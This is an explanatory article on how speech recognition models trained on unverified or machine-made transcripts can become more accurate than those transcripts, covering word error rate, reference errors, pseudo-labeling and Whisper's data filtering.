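# Speech recognition models that exceed the transcripts they were trained on

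## What does it mean for a speech recognizer to exceed its transcripts?

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into written text. Modern recognizers are neural networks that learn from recordings paired with transcripts. The network produces text for a recording, and a training procedure compares that text with the transcript and makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to bring the two closer. The procedure does not distinguish correct transcripts from wrong ones, so if a speaker said "kitchen" and the transcript has "chicken", training pushes the network toward "chicken".

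On that description, a recognizer should be about as accurate as its transcripts and no better. Yet developers now train recognizers on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio with unchecked transcripts, and some of these models make fewer mistakes than the transcripts contain. Stating this result precisely takes care because of how the field counts mistakes and because researchers use "better than its labels" for several different comparisons.

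### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, a family of recognizers that OpenAI released in 2022, uses 16,000 of them per second. Most recognizers first convert these measurements into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that Whisper uses 80 pitch bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, and 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. A 30-second clip, the most that Whisper takes in at once, becomes 3,000 columns, called frames, of 80 numbers each.

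The frames go into an encoder, a stack of network layers that turns them into a shorter sequence of descriptions, each reflecting the surrounding audio as well as its own moment. Whisper's encoder halves the sequence, so that each of its 1,500 steps covers 20 milliseconds. The transcript still has far fewer letters than the sequence has steps, and it doesn't mark which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. In their survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) classify recognizers by how they align sound with letters. Three designs are common.

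Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assigns a probability, at every encoder step, to each letter and to an extra "blank" symbol. To read the result, one merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks. Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, works through the word "team" over eight steps: "blank, t, e, a, a, blank, m, blank" gives "team", and so does "t, blank, e, blank, blank, a, blank, m". The probability of a transcript is the sum over all the paths that collapse to it:

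P(text | audio) = Σ over paths [ Π over steps P(symbol at step t | encoder output at step t) ]

The product inside the brackets is the important part. Given the audio, the symbol at one step does not depend on the symbols chosen at other steps. This makes CTC fast, since the network can compute all steps at once, but the output layer has no mechanism for noticing that it is spelling a word that doesn't exist. (A powerful encoder picks up some of the regularities of the language anyway.)

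A transducer adds a second, small network that takes the text produced so far as input. At each encoder step the model may emit several symbols or none, and a blank moves it to the next step. If the encoder uses no future audio, the model's output depends only on the earlier text and the audio so far. Li gives this as the reason transducers became the industry's favorite for live transcription.

The encoder-decoder design drops explicit alignment. A decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each token it computes a fresh set of weights over all the encoder's steps, a mechanism known as attention. It stops when it emits a special end symbol. The probability of the whole text is

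P(text | audio) = Π over tokens P(token u | audio, tokens 1 to u − 1)

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so training on transcripts also teaches the decoder which words tend to follow which. This makes the decoder a language model as well as a transcriber, and Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In some newer systems, the decoder is a large language model that was first trained on text alone.

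All of these designs remain in use. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues keep a running comparison of recognizers in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). For March 2026, they counted 32 open models with an ordinary Transformer decoder, 26 with CTC, 12 with a large language model and 8 with a transducer, counting a few hybrids twice. The encoder can be the same in each case. Meta's recognizer for more than 1,600 languages, described in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), pairs one kind of encoder with either a single CTC layer or a Transformer decoder.

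A model's design affects what happens when its training transcripts are bad. A decoder that models the language well can turn garbled audio into the sentence the speaker probably said. The same ability lets it write a sentence when nobody spoke. Fluent text that matches nothing said in the audio is called hallucination. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played 42 clips of empty-room noise to Whisper large-v3, and the model wrote words for 61.9% of them. In *From Weak Labels to Strong Results*, Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2025) chose a model without an internal language model for their experiments on faulty classroom transcripts, because the damage done by bad transcripts is then easier to measure.

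### Counting mistakes

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the recognizer's output with a reference transcript, meaning the transcript that the test treats as correct, in the way that needs the fewest edits. Then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "she left the keys on the kitchen table" and the recognizer writes "she left keys on the chicken table today". The output is missing one "the" (a deletion), has "chicken" for "kitchen" (a substitution) and ends with a "today" that nobody said (an insertion). That makes three errors against eight reference words, a WER of 37.5%.

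Word error rate (WER) divides the number of errors by the number of words in the reference, so it has no upper limit. Attia and colleagues give an example with the six-word reference "Everybody talks about happiness these days". A model they had trained on thoroughly corrupted transcripts produced seven fragments, beginning "e bod tal abou". None matches a reference word, so there are six substitutions and one insertion, and the WER is 7/6, or 116.67%.

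Runaway output pushes WER much higher. Whisper's decoder sometimes falls into a loop. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the speaker read a ten-word sentence about an officer named Boyd and Whisper large-v3 produced "the 1st day of" over and over. If such a loop runs to 60 words and none of them is in the reference, it counts as ten substitutions and 50 insertions, a WER of 600% on that clip.

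A few repetition loops can change which of two models has the lower WER. On 511 clips of Indian-accented English, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 19.0% for Whisper large-v3 and 17.6% for Whisper small, a model about a sixth of its size. The large model substituted fewer words (8.3% of the reference against 12.9%), but it inserted 495 extra words, 43% of them from repetition loops. A lower WER alone therefore doesn't show that a student recognizes speech better than its teacher, since the student may only loop less often.

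WER also can't be calculated when the correct transcript is empty, as it is for music or silence, because the formula divides by N, which is then zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts how often the model emits any text. The reference may also contain errors, a problem serious enough to need separate treatment.

### Where imperfect transcripts come from

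Careful transcription is expensive. Attia and colleagues cite prices above $150 per hour of speech. At that rate, transcribing the 680,000 hours used to train the first Whisper models would have cost more than $100 million. Developers therefore settle for weak transcripts, meaning training transcripts that nobody has verified.

Some transcripts were made in a hurry or for another purpose. Attia and colleagues studied 5,235 hours of recorded American elementary-school mathematics lessons, most of which had human transcripts that were never meant for training a recognizer. The transcribers did not write down every word, left out all names to protect privacy, and marked some intelligible passages as unintelligible. Their timestamps are often wrong by tens of seconds, so when software cuts a lesson into short clips, a clip's transcript may include the end of the previous sentence.

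Web captions are far more plentiful. Radford and colleagues collected Whisper's training data by pairing audio on the internet with whatever transcripts accompanied it. They removed the transcripts they could recognize as bad, trained a first model, and inspected the sources on which it did worst. They still found transcripts that covered only part of the speech or did not line up with it. Their filters had also missed captions generated by an older recognizer, so some "web transcripts" are unlabeled machine output.

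Developers also routinely produce machine transcripts on purpose, to use as training targets. Such a transcript is called a pseudo-label; the model that writes it is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Zolkepli lists Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and Granary, a 25-language corpus from NVIDIA, as products of Whisper's pseudo-labels. *Pandemonium* (2026), a system for transcribing one chosen speaker in a conversation, starts with 5,400 hours of overlapping talk labeled by an existing recognizer and removes labels that have suspicious repetitions or are in the wrong language. Other teams use several teachers at once. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes 50,000 hours of long recordings for which several recognizers supplied candidate transcripts and a filter discarded clips above a 5% error threshold.

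Finally, in self-training, the teacher is the model itself or an earlier model of the same kind. Developers often repeat the process, using each improved version to relabel the audio for the next. This case is the most puzzling because the model could already produce all the labels that the student learns from.

### Four meanings of "exceed"

A report that a recognizer exceeds its transcripts can refer to any of the following comparisons.

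| What the student does | Compared with | On which audio |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects its labels | The training transcripts themselves | The clips those transcripts belong to |
| Beats its teacher | The model that wrote the labels | New recordings |
| Beats human labels | An identical model trained on human transcripts | New recordings |
| Matches professionals | Paid human transcribers | New recordings |

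None of them implies any of the others, and published results already show several of the possible combinations.

A student model trained on its teacher's transcripts can outperform the same model trained on human transcripts and still do worse than its teacher. In *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label*, Hwang, Sim and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a voice search recognizer with 155 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its WER was 5.9% when trained on human labels and 5.1% when trained on the teacher's pseudo-labels, with the same architecture and training settings. This supports the paper's title, although 440,000 of the roughly 575,000 hours in the "human" condition carried filtered YouTube transcripts. The teacher, which had 600 million parameters, reached a WER of 4.1% on the same task.

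The reverse also happens. Attia and colleagues took recordings of TED talks and damaged every training transcript at random. Each word had a 5% chance of deletion, a 20% chance of giving way to a soundalike or a misspelling, and a 5% chance of repetition, while half of the sentences also gained or lost words at the edges. That comes to something like 30 errors per hundred words. The model trained on this material had a WER of 9.73% on intact test transcripts, far better than its labels. The same model trained on the undamaged transcripts had 7.40%. So it exceeded its transcripts by a wide margin and would still have been better off with correct ones. (Strictly, the label errors are on the training talks and the 9.73% is on new ones, so this is not quite a measurement of label correction on the same clips. Random damage is also kinder to a student than the repeated mistakes of a real teacher.)

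Correcting the labels on training clips and transcribing new audio well are separate abilities. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes a related distinction between "pseudolabel correction", where the student outperforms the labels it was trained on, and "coverage expansion", where it does well on examples the teacher didn't label. A student might memorize the errors in its training transcripts yet transcribe unfamiliar recordings better than its teacher. Another might correct the labels on the telephone calls it was trained on but do worse than its teacher on lectures.

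Whether a student model beats its teacher on new recordings can depend on the length of the audio. On the leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues, Distil-Whisper large-v3.5, a smaller student of Whisper large-v3, has a lower average WER than its teacher on short English clips (7.21% against 7.44%) but a higher WER on long recordings (11.7% against 11.2%).

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings. Four services used only people, and their error rate was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 points lower than Whisper's. Whisper came close to matching the professionals, but the sample was small. This comparison alone cannot show that Whisper exceeds the web captions it was trained on, because it does not measure how accurate those captions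 were. A recognizer trained on professional transcripts could match professionals without correcting any of its training transcripts, and one trained on very poor captions could make half as many errors as they contain and still be far below professional standard.

### Weak and strong

Outside speech research, the idea that a model can exceed its supervision is best known as weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) for cases in which a more capable student model performs better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it was trained on. They used small language models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

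Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR). It needs three numbers: the performance of the weak supervisor, the performance of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and the performance of the same student trained on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. Since a lower WER is better, the formula for speech is

PGR = (WER of teacher − WER of student) / (WER of teacher − WER of student trained on correct labels)

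Suppose the teacher's WER is 20%, the student's is 14%, and the same student would reach 10% if trained on correct labels. The student has closed 6 points of the 10-point gap, so its PGR is 60%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. When the weak transcripts are web captions and there is no single teacher to test, the captions' error rate can replace the teacher's if it has been measured.

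The formula assumes that the teacher is worse than the ceiling. If it isn't, the result is meaningless. In the voice-search figures from Hwang and colleagues, with the human-label model as the ceiling, the student is one point worse than its teacher. The formula still gives (4.1 − 5.1) / (4.1 − 5.9), or about 56% recovery, because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

Burns and colleagues distinguish their work from most earlier research on teachers and students by making the student much more capable than the teacher, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes the same distinction. Speech developers usually have no reason to use a much weaker teacher. They want accurate labels, so they choose the best teacher they can run, and they often want a student small enough for a phone or fast enough for live captions. The teacher in the voice-search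 work had nearly four times as many parameters as the student. In self-training, the two are typically the same size.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its strength. *Trust Functions* (2026), a study of language models, defines "weak" and "strong" by the number of parameters. The model that labeled *VietSuperSpeech* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese conversation, has only 30 million parameters and would count as very weak by that definition. But it had beaten models 3 to 50 times its size on two standard Vietnamese tests, and the dataset's developers chose it partly for its accuracy. A larger student might well start out less accurate than such a teacher.

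A student can therefore exceed its teacher without having greater capacity. When the student is smaller than its teacher or identical to it, the improvement must come from the audio, the selection of labels or the way the student was trained.

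## Can word error rate show that a student beats its labels?

Word error rate (WER) can show that a student beats its labels if the test's reference transcripts don't repeat the labels' mistakes. This requires a separately written set of transcripts, because scoring a student against its own training transcripts penalizes it for correcting them. If web captions are wrong on 10% of their words, a student that transcribes the same audio perfectly gets a WER of about 10% against them, while a student that has memorized the captions gets 0%. Researchers mostly rely on a handful of public test sets, which have their own mistakes and transcription conventions.

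### Wrong references

Errors in the reference can give a worse system the lower WER. Suppose a test's reference is wrong on 2% of the words. System A is wrong on a different 1%, but its WER is 3%, because the 2% where A is right and the reference is wrong also count as errors. System B is wrong on 2% of the words, but half of its mistakes are the same wrong words that appear in the reference, so they count as correct. That leaves 1% where only B is wrong and 1% where only the reference is wrong, so B's WER is 2%.

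For substituted words, the general rule is

measured WER = e + r − 2c − d

where e is the system's true error rate, r is the reference's error rate, c is the share of words on which both have the same wrong word, and d is the share on which they are wrong in different ways. If no system shares the reference's mistakes, r raises every score by about the same amount and the ranking stands. Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, make this point about annotation errors that fall at random. A constant r also cancels out of the performance gap recovered, which is a ratio of differences. It does make percentage improvements look smaller: a true drop from 4% to 3% removes a quarter of the errors, but with r at 2% it appears as a drop from 6% to 5%, or a sixth.

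The ranking may be wrong when c differs between systems. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found large differences in c among 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a popular test set of European Parliament recordings. They flagged a passage of the reference as wrong when four recognizers all made the same correction, and 93% of these flags matched changes in a hand-corrected version. About 3% of the reference words and 40% of the clips had a flag. The speaker often says "Thank you, Mr President" where the reference has only "Mr President".

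The six models with the lowest WER, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the flagged errors in the reference. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%. The reference has errors on 3% of its words, so copying 18% to 30% of them lowers a model's WER by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points, and copying 10% lowers it by 0.3. The six models led the others by at least 0.7 points, so copying may explain a good part of their lead. Lebryk and colleagues also note that any model with a WER below 3% on this test must be reproducing reference errors.

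Mishearing alone does not explain these errors, because several models transcribed the disputed words correctly when the researchers cut a clip down to just those words. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a clip had a similar effect. Something in the sound of a VoxPopuli recording apparently leads the models to reproduce VoxPopuli's transcription habits. Lebryk and colleagues do not know how training produces this, but they note that most of the models that copied heavily trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, which trained on 40 million hours with weak transcripts, seldom copied. If that pattern holds more widely, public test sets understate how well models trained on weak transcripts perform relative to models trained on smaller, curated collections.

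Correcting errors in the reference transcripts can change WER by several points, and by different amounts for different models. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, reviewers corrected parts of VoxPopuli and of Earnings22, a set of corporate earnings calls. One VoxPopuli reference had "third counties" for "third countries". The average model's WER fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. On VoxPopuli, WER fell by 5.1 points for Whisper large-v3 but rose by 1.4 for Google's Chirp 2, so the difference between their scores shifted by 6.5 points although neither model had changed. The company dropped a third test set, of recorded meetings, because correcting it would have taken too many judgment calls.

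### Differences of style

Much of what WER counts as error is a difference in transcription style, such as whether the transcriber keeps every "um" and false start. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) tested recognizers on 16 podcast episodes that had both a verbatim transcript and a lightly edited one. They also computed a WER that accepts either version wherever the two differ. Their employer, the transcription company Rev, sells a recognizer that can write in both styles.

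| Recognizer | WER, verbatim reference | WER, edited reference | WER, either accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's speech service | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% |
| Rev, edited setting | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% |

Rev's edited setting ranks last of the three against the verbatim reference and first against the edited one. When either style counts as correct, the three are within 0.21 points of each other. A student that learned from edited captions could therefore score worse than its teacher on one set of references and better on another, with the same recordings and the same output. Rev's own transcribers wrote the references, which McNamara and colleagues think gives Rev's recognizer a slight advantage.

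The usual remedy is text normalization, which rewrites both the output and the reference in a common format before scoring. Whisper's normalizer removes punctuation, capitals and filler words, expands contractions, standardizes numbers, and changes British spellings to American ones. Radford and colleagues report that normalization cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the references, such as a space in the middle of every contraction.

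"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" warns that its text normalization rules may suit Whisper better than other models. Whisper's developers wrote the rules by looking for places where word error rate (WER) penalized Whisper for harmless differences, such as "you're" for "you are" or "$68 million" for "sixty-eight million dollars". They compared their normalizer with one that another research group had developed independently. The two had similar effects on most datasets, but on three (Wall Street Journal readings and two sets of telephone calls), the Whisper rules lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than that of other models.

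Normalization also leaves many differences in transcription style. On the podcasts, removing filler words and applying Whisper's rules lowered the WER of OpenAI's service only from 11.21% to 10.31%, compared with 5.45% when it was scored against two references. Such rules don't catch whole phrases that a speaker repeats, or crosstalk that one transcriber wrote down and the recognizer skipped.

Even after normalization, WER can improve because a model has learned a dataset's transcription style. Sedukhin and Kostin trained Whisper medium further on Sova-RuDevices, a collection of Russian voice messages, and tested it at intervals on 500 clips from the same collection. Measured against the original references, its WER improved by about 3 points, whichever normalizer they used. They then transcribed the 500 clips again from scratch, listing every acceptable wording and marking unclear speech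 with a wildcard that matches anything. Measured against these new references, its WER did not improve. The model had learned the dataset's style, including its spelling of a common swear word. Any student whose training transcripts come from the same collection as the test can gain in this way without recognizing words any better.

### How much people disagree

Word error rate (WER) is usually measured against a human transcript, but people transcribe the same audio differently. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a WER of 2.57% between two human transcripts of 100 clips from American radio, where much of the speech is clear and planned. That is half the 5.14% it reports for its recognizer on a larger sample. Casual speech is harder to transcribe. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*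 (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same African American English recordings and found that the WER between pairs ranged from 10% to 20%. The closest pair came from the same company and followed the same style guide.

Researchers have made large claims based on much smaller differences than this. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), the first claim that a recognizer had matched people on conversational speech came in 2017, based on WERs of 5.8% and 11% for the system and 5.9% and 11.3% for human transcribers. A change of style guide could easily reverse these margins of 0.1 and 0.3 points.

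The same caution applies to the comparison of Whisper with professional transcribers. Radford and colleagues ran it because unclear speech and faulty labels limit how low the WER can go on any test set, and professionals' scores help estimate that limit. The 25 recordings came from Kincaid46, which blogs had used to compare recognizers, and included broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings. Whisper's WER was only 1.15 percentage points higher than that of the best transcription service.

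How Whisper is run matters about as much. On Kincaid46 as a whole, its WER was 9.69% when it chose the most probable token at each step and 8.41% with the full set of rules that Radford and colleagues devised for long recordings. The gaps between Whisper and the services are therefore too small to support a confident ranking.

### Familiar and unfamiliar recordings

An in-distribution test uses recordings from a source that also supplied training data, such as new clips from the same audiobook collection. An out-of-distribution test uses recordings from a source the model did not train on. A model can do very well on the first and poorly on the second. Radford and colleagues recount that in 2015 a recognizer called Deep Speech 2 reached a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, against 5.8% for people. Later models reached 1.4%, yet models trained on LibriSpeech still made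 about twice as many errors as a person on other datasets. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is because a human transcriber usually has no practice on the test's source, while the model has trained on hundreds of hours of it, so the same test measures different abilities in people and models.

A low WER on new sources can itself have two causes: the model may be better at everything, or it may lose less than usual when the source changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated these with a measure called effective robustness:

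effective robustness = accuracy on the new source − accuracy predicted from the familiar test

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many ordinary models, 78 of them in the study of image classifiers. In the study's example, one model drops from 80% accuracy on the familiar test to 75% on the new one, and a second drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests. But if the curve predicts 68% on the new test for the first model and 79% for the second, their effective robustness is 7 points and −3 points respectively.

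A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report the change in accuracy on the new source. For a student and its teacher, the difference in accuracy shows which is better on new recordings, and effective robustness helps explain why.

Radford and colleagues compared a Whisper model with a LibriSpeech-trained model that had the same WER on LibriSpeech. On other datasets, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. However, only one of the two models had trained on LibriSpeech. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows with image classifiers that when two groups of models have trained on different datasets, controlling for performance on the test set that matches one group's training data can lead to a different conclusion than controlling for performance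 on the other's. It recommends controlling for both. A teacher and student that learned from different audio should be compared the same way.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison requires the teacher and student to use the same decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. In *Distil-Whisper* (2023), the student's WER on long recordings was 11.6%. The teacher's was 11.7% with the same decoding method, but 10.4% with its own slower one. To limit the effect of repetition loops, Sedukhin and Kostin count any run of more than four inserted words as four.

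Both models' outputs should go through the same normalizer, ideally one whose rules nobody tuned on either model. The Open ASR Leaderboard applies one normalizer, based on Whisper's, to every model. When Whisper is compared with its own student, any bias probably mostly cancels, since the student has learned Whisper's way of writing. It may not cancel when a student of Whisper is compared with a model trained on human transcripts.

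The test recordings should be equally familiar to both models. If only the student has trained on parliamentary speeches, a win on VoxPopuli shows adaptation to parliamentary speeches. New recordings are safest. Lebryk and colleagues collected European Parliament sessions from June 2026, later than any of their models' training data, and found that the copying of reference errors often weakened in voices from those sessions. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Hugging Face, 2026) introduced private test sets from two data companies. Hugging Face concedes that a model could still benefit from similar training data, and it leaves the private sets out of the leaderboard's default average.

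Human-verified transcripts can help a student that never trains on them. Distil-Whisper's developers discarded every pseudo-label that differed from the dataset's existing transcript by a WER of more than 10%. The student trained only on Whisper's text, but the existing transcripts determined which of that text it saw. Developers also use verified transcripts to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep. A teacher that had no such help should get it before the comparison, for example through further training on the same verified transcripts. Otherwise, the student may win because of the additional human information rather than the pseudo-labels.

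## How do models trained on unchecked web transcripts become better than those transcripts?

A model can become better than its web transcripts if their mistakes vary from one recording to the next. Over thousands of hours, the sound of a word appears with its correct spelling far more often than with any particular wrong one, so the correct spelling becomes the model's most probable output. The model still learns mistakes that most of the transcripts share, and it learns nothing useful from text unrelated to the audio. Developers also discard the worst transcripts for this reason, and some early projects discarded nearly all of them.

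### Captions before Whisper

Television captions were an early source of free transcripts. In 1997, Witbrock and Hauptmann reported in *Improving Acoustic Models by Watching Television* that captions for news broadcasts had an error rate of 15.7% against professional transcripts. Their own recognizer had a word error rate of 62.2%. But the captioners and the recognizer made largely independent mistakes, so any stretch where the two texts agreed was probably correct.

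If the two error rates are treated, roughly, as independent chances per word, both texts are wrong on about 10% of the words (0.157 × 0.622) and both are right on about 32% (0.843 × 0.378). If the texts have the same wrong word for one in a hundred of the words both get wrong, only about 0.3% of the words on which they agree are wrong.

Witbrock and Hauptmann looked for runs of at least three matching words and trimmed the first and last word of each, because their boundaries in the audio were uncertain. They kept 4.5% of the spoken words, or under three minutes per hour of television. Further training on about 3,000 of these phrases lowered the WER on a separate half-hour program to 59.5%. They acknowledged the objection that the method selects speech the recognizer already gets right.

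Four years later, in *Portability Issues for Speech Recognition Technologies*, Lamel, Lefevre and colleagues used a recognizer to transcribe the training audio and captions to check the transcripts. Their first recognizer, trained on one hour of hand-transcribed news, had a WER of 33.3%. They used it to transcribe hundreds of hours of broadcasts, then trained new models on the passages that matched the captions. Training on 188 hours of these passages lowered the WER to 19.4%, compared with 20.2% without the caption check and 18.0% with 123 hours of careful manual transcripts. The check helped less than they had expected, perhaps because the recognizer's language model had already been trained on the captions. They called the approach lightly supervised training, a name that appears again in *Lightly supervised and unsupervised acoustic model training* (Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, 2002).

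None of these recognizers was more accurate than the captions. In an earlier American government check of ten hours from the same broadcast collection, captions and careful transcripts differed on about 12% of the words, well below 19.4%. Captions could improve a recognizer in those years because they were more accurate than the recognizer's own transcripts.

Google's transcripts were messier. YouTube lets video owners upload transcripts, and Liao, McDermott and Senior found in *Large Scale Deep Neural Network Acoustic Modeling with Semi-Supervised Training Data* (2013) that many of these were product advertisements with no relation to the speech. Removing transcripts that contained web links or unusual characters, or were in the wrong language, reduced 26,000 hours of video to 14,000. For each remaining video, they built a small language model from the uploaded transcript alone and ran their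 recognizer with it. They kept only "islands of confidence", stretches where at least 50 consecutive words of the recognizer's output matched the transcript, which totaled 1,450 hours.

A network trained on these islands had a WER of 47.5% on popular YouTube videos, compared with 44.9% when trained on 764 hours of hand-transcribed material, mostly news, and 44.0% when trained on both. The uploaded transcripts were useful mainly for the kind of audio they came from. On broadcast news, adding them to the hand-transcribed material raised the WER slightly, from 12.5% to 12.9%.

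*Lattice-based lightly-supervised acoustic model training* (Fainberg, Klejch and colleagues, 2019) reports that selecting text by its agreement with a recognizer was still typical in 2019. The collections had grown by then. *Neural Speech Recognizer* (Soltau, Liao and Sak, 2016) describes a recognizer trained on 125,000 hours of partly supervised speech.

### Why scattered mistakes do little harm

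Training raises the probability that the model gives to the words in the transcript. Suppose that across many similar clips of someone saying "kitchen", 80% of the transcripts have "kitchen", 8% have "chicken", and the rest have various other words. Let q be these shares and P the model's probabilities. The average training loss for the word is

loss = − Σ over words [ q(word | audio) × log P(word | audio) ]

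and it is smallest when P equals q. The best-trained model therefore gives "kitchen" a probability of 80%. When it transcribes, it normally writes the most probable word, so it writes "kitchen" every time. One label in five was wrong, and none of the output is.

This argument is idealized. No two clips are identical, so it holds only if the model treats similar clips alike instead of memorizing each one along with the mistake in its transcript. The correct word must also be the most common label for its sound. If most transcribers leave out "um", the model's most probable output will leave it out too.

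Attia and colleagues tested how far this argument holds using TED talks. With scattered errors in a quarter of the training transcripts, their model's WER rose only from 7.40% to 7.50%, and with errors in half of them it rose to 7.89%. They then misspelled or deleted every word in the chosen transcripts. The WER was 12.72% when they did this to a quarter of the transcripts and 46.73% when they did it to half, although the other half were perfect.

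The model's 46.73% WER seems to understate what it learned. The model writes letter by letter and has no language model, so it can mix pieces of correct and incorrect spellings into words that don't exist. When Attia and colleagues added a language model to choose among the candidates, the WER fell to 10.57%. The model's probabilities still contained much of the correct spelling, which picking the most probable letter at each step had failed to recover. With every transcript ruined, adding the language model only lowered the WER to 52.40%.

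Some networks are also more sensitive to transcript errors than others. *Semi-Supervised Training in Deep Learning Acoustic Model* (Huang, Wang and Gong, 2016) compared several kinds of network as the training transcripts got worse. For each one-point relative increase in the transcripts' error rate, the WER rose by half a point in a plain network but by a full point in an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier sounds. More powerful networks might therefore copy more of their transcripts' mistakes, which was a reason to doubt that a very large model could learn well from web captions.

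### How OpenAI prepared Whisper's data

About 438,000 of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio are English speech with English transcripts. Another 117,000 hours are in 96 other languages, and the remaining 125,000 hours are non-English speech paired with English translations. Radford and colleagues did little to standardize the text, so the model learned to write punctuation and capitals as they appear on the web.

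"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" describes first trying to remove captions written by other recognizers, because research on machine translation had found that mixing human and machine-made text in the training data can do considerable harm. Formatting helped identify these captions. The older recognizers' output often had no commas, question marks or paragraph breaks, and a transcript entirely in capitals or lower case was very unlikely to be human work.

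Radford and colleagues then used one program to identify the language of the audio and another to identify the language of the text. If the languages differed, the researchers kept the pair as a translation example when the text was English and dropped it otherwise. Errors in this step put a great deal of English audio into the Welsh translation data. The researchers also removed near-duplicate transcripts.

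Whisper's developers cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each one with the part of the transcript that fell within it. They kept a sample of the segments without speech and trained the model to produce a "no speech" marker for them, though Whisper still sometimes outputs text when the audio is silent.

In the last step, Radford and colleagues inspected by hand the sources on which a first model did worst. They ranked the sources by both error rate and size so that they could remove the largest bad ones quickly. A high error rate here means that the model's output still often differs from a source's transcripts after training on them. Witbrock and Hauptmann had also used disagreement with a recognizer to identify suspicious text in 1997. But OpenAI applied this principle to whole sources and had people decide which to remove, so Whisper could still learn from passages that the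 first model had got wrong.

The original Whisper models went through the training data only two to three times, so Radford and colleagues considered overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, a minor concern. They also briefly trained the finished models on transcripts without speaker labels, because early versions tended to guess who was speaking.

### More hours of equally imperfect captions

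Radford and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects performance by training the medium-sized Whisper model, which has 769 million parameters, on samples of different sizes from the dataset. The English figures below are averages over 12 test sets, and the multilingual figures come from one test covering many languages.

| Hours of training audio | WER, English | WER, multilingual |
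|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The samples all come from the same collection, so their transcripts should be about equally bad. The English WER still fell by two thirds as the samples grew, from 30.5% to 9.9%. If the quality of the captions limits how low the WER of a model this size can go, that limit is no higher than 9.9%. A model also needs a lot of data to become better than its transcripts. The one trained on the smallest sample is probably worse than the captions it learned from.

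Before running these experiments, Radford and colleagues worried that accuracy might level off at the quality of the dataset, possibly far below human accuracy. They also worried that larger models might exploit quirks of the captions and do worse on recordings from new sources. The experiments did not support the second worry, since larger models did no worse in English and did better in other languages, in translation and in identifying languages.

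The first worry is harder to settle, because English accuracy did level off. The last step in the table multiplies the data by 12.5 but lowers WER by only one point. Gains from larger models also shrank. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) later tested the Whisper models on 14 English sets of short recordings and found an average WER of 20.1% for the smallest, 13.7% for one with 244 million parameters, 12.4% for the medium one and 12.1% for the second version of the largest. Radford and colleagues suggest that more data helped little because English was approaching human accuracy. They also suggest that the models may have needed longer training and more parameters, or that extra data may have had little left to offer. None of their experiments changed only the quality of the transcripts, so bad labels remain another possible cause.

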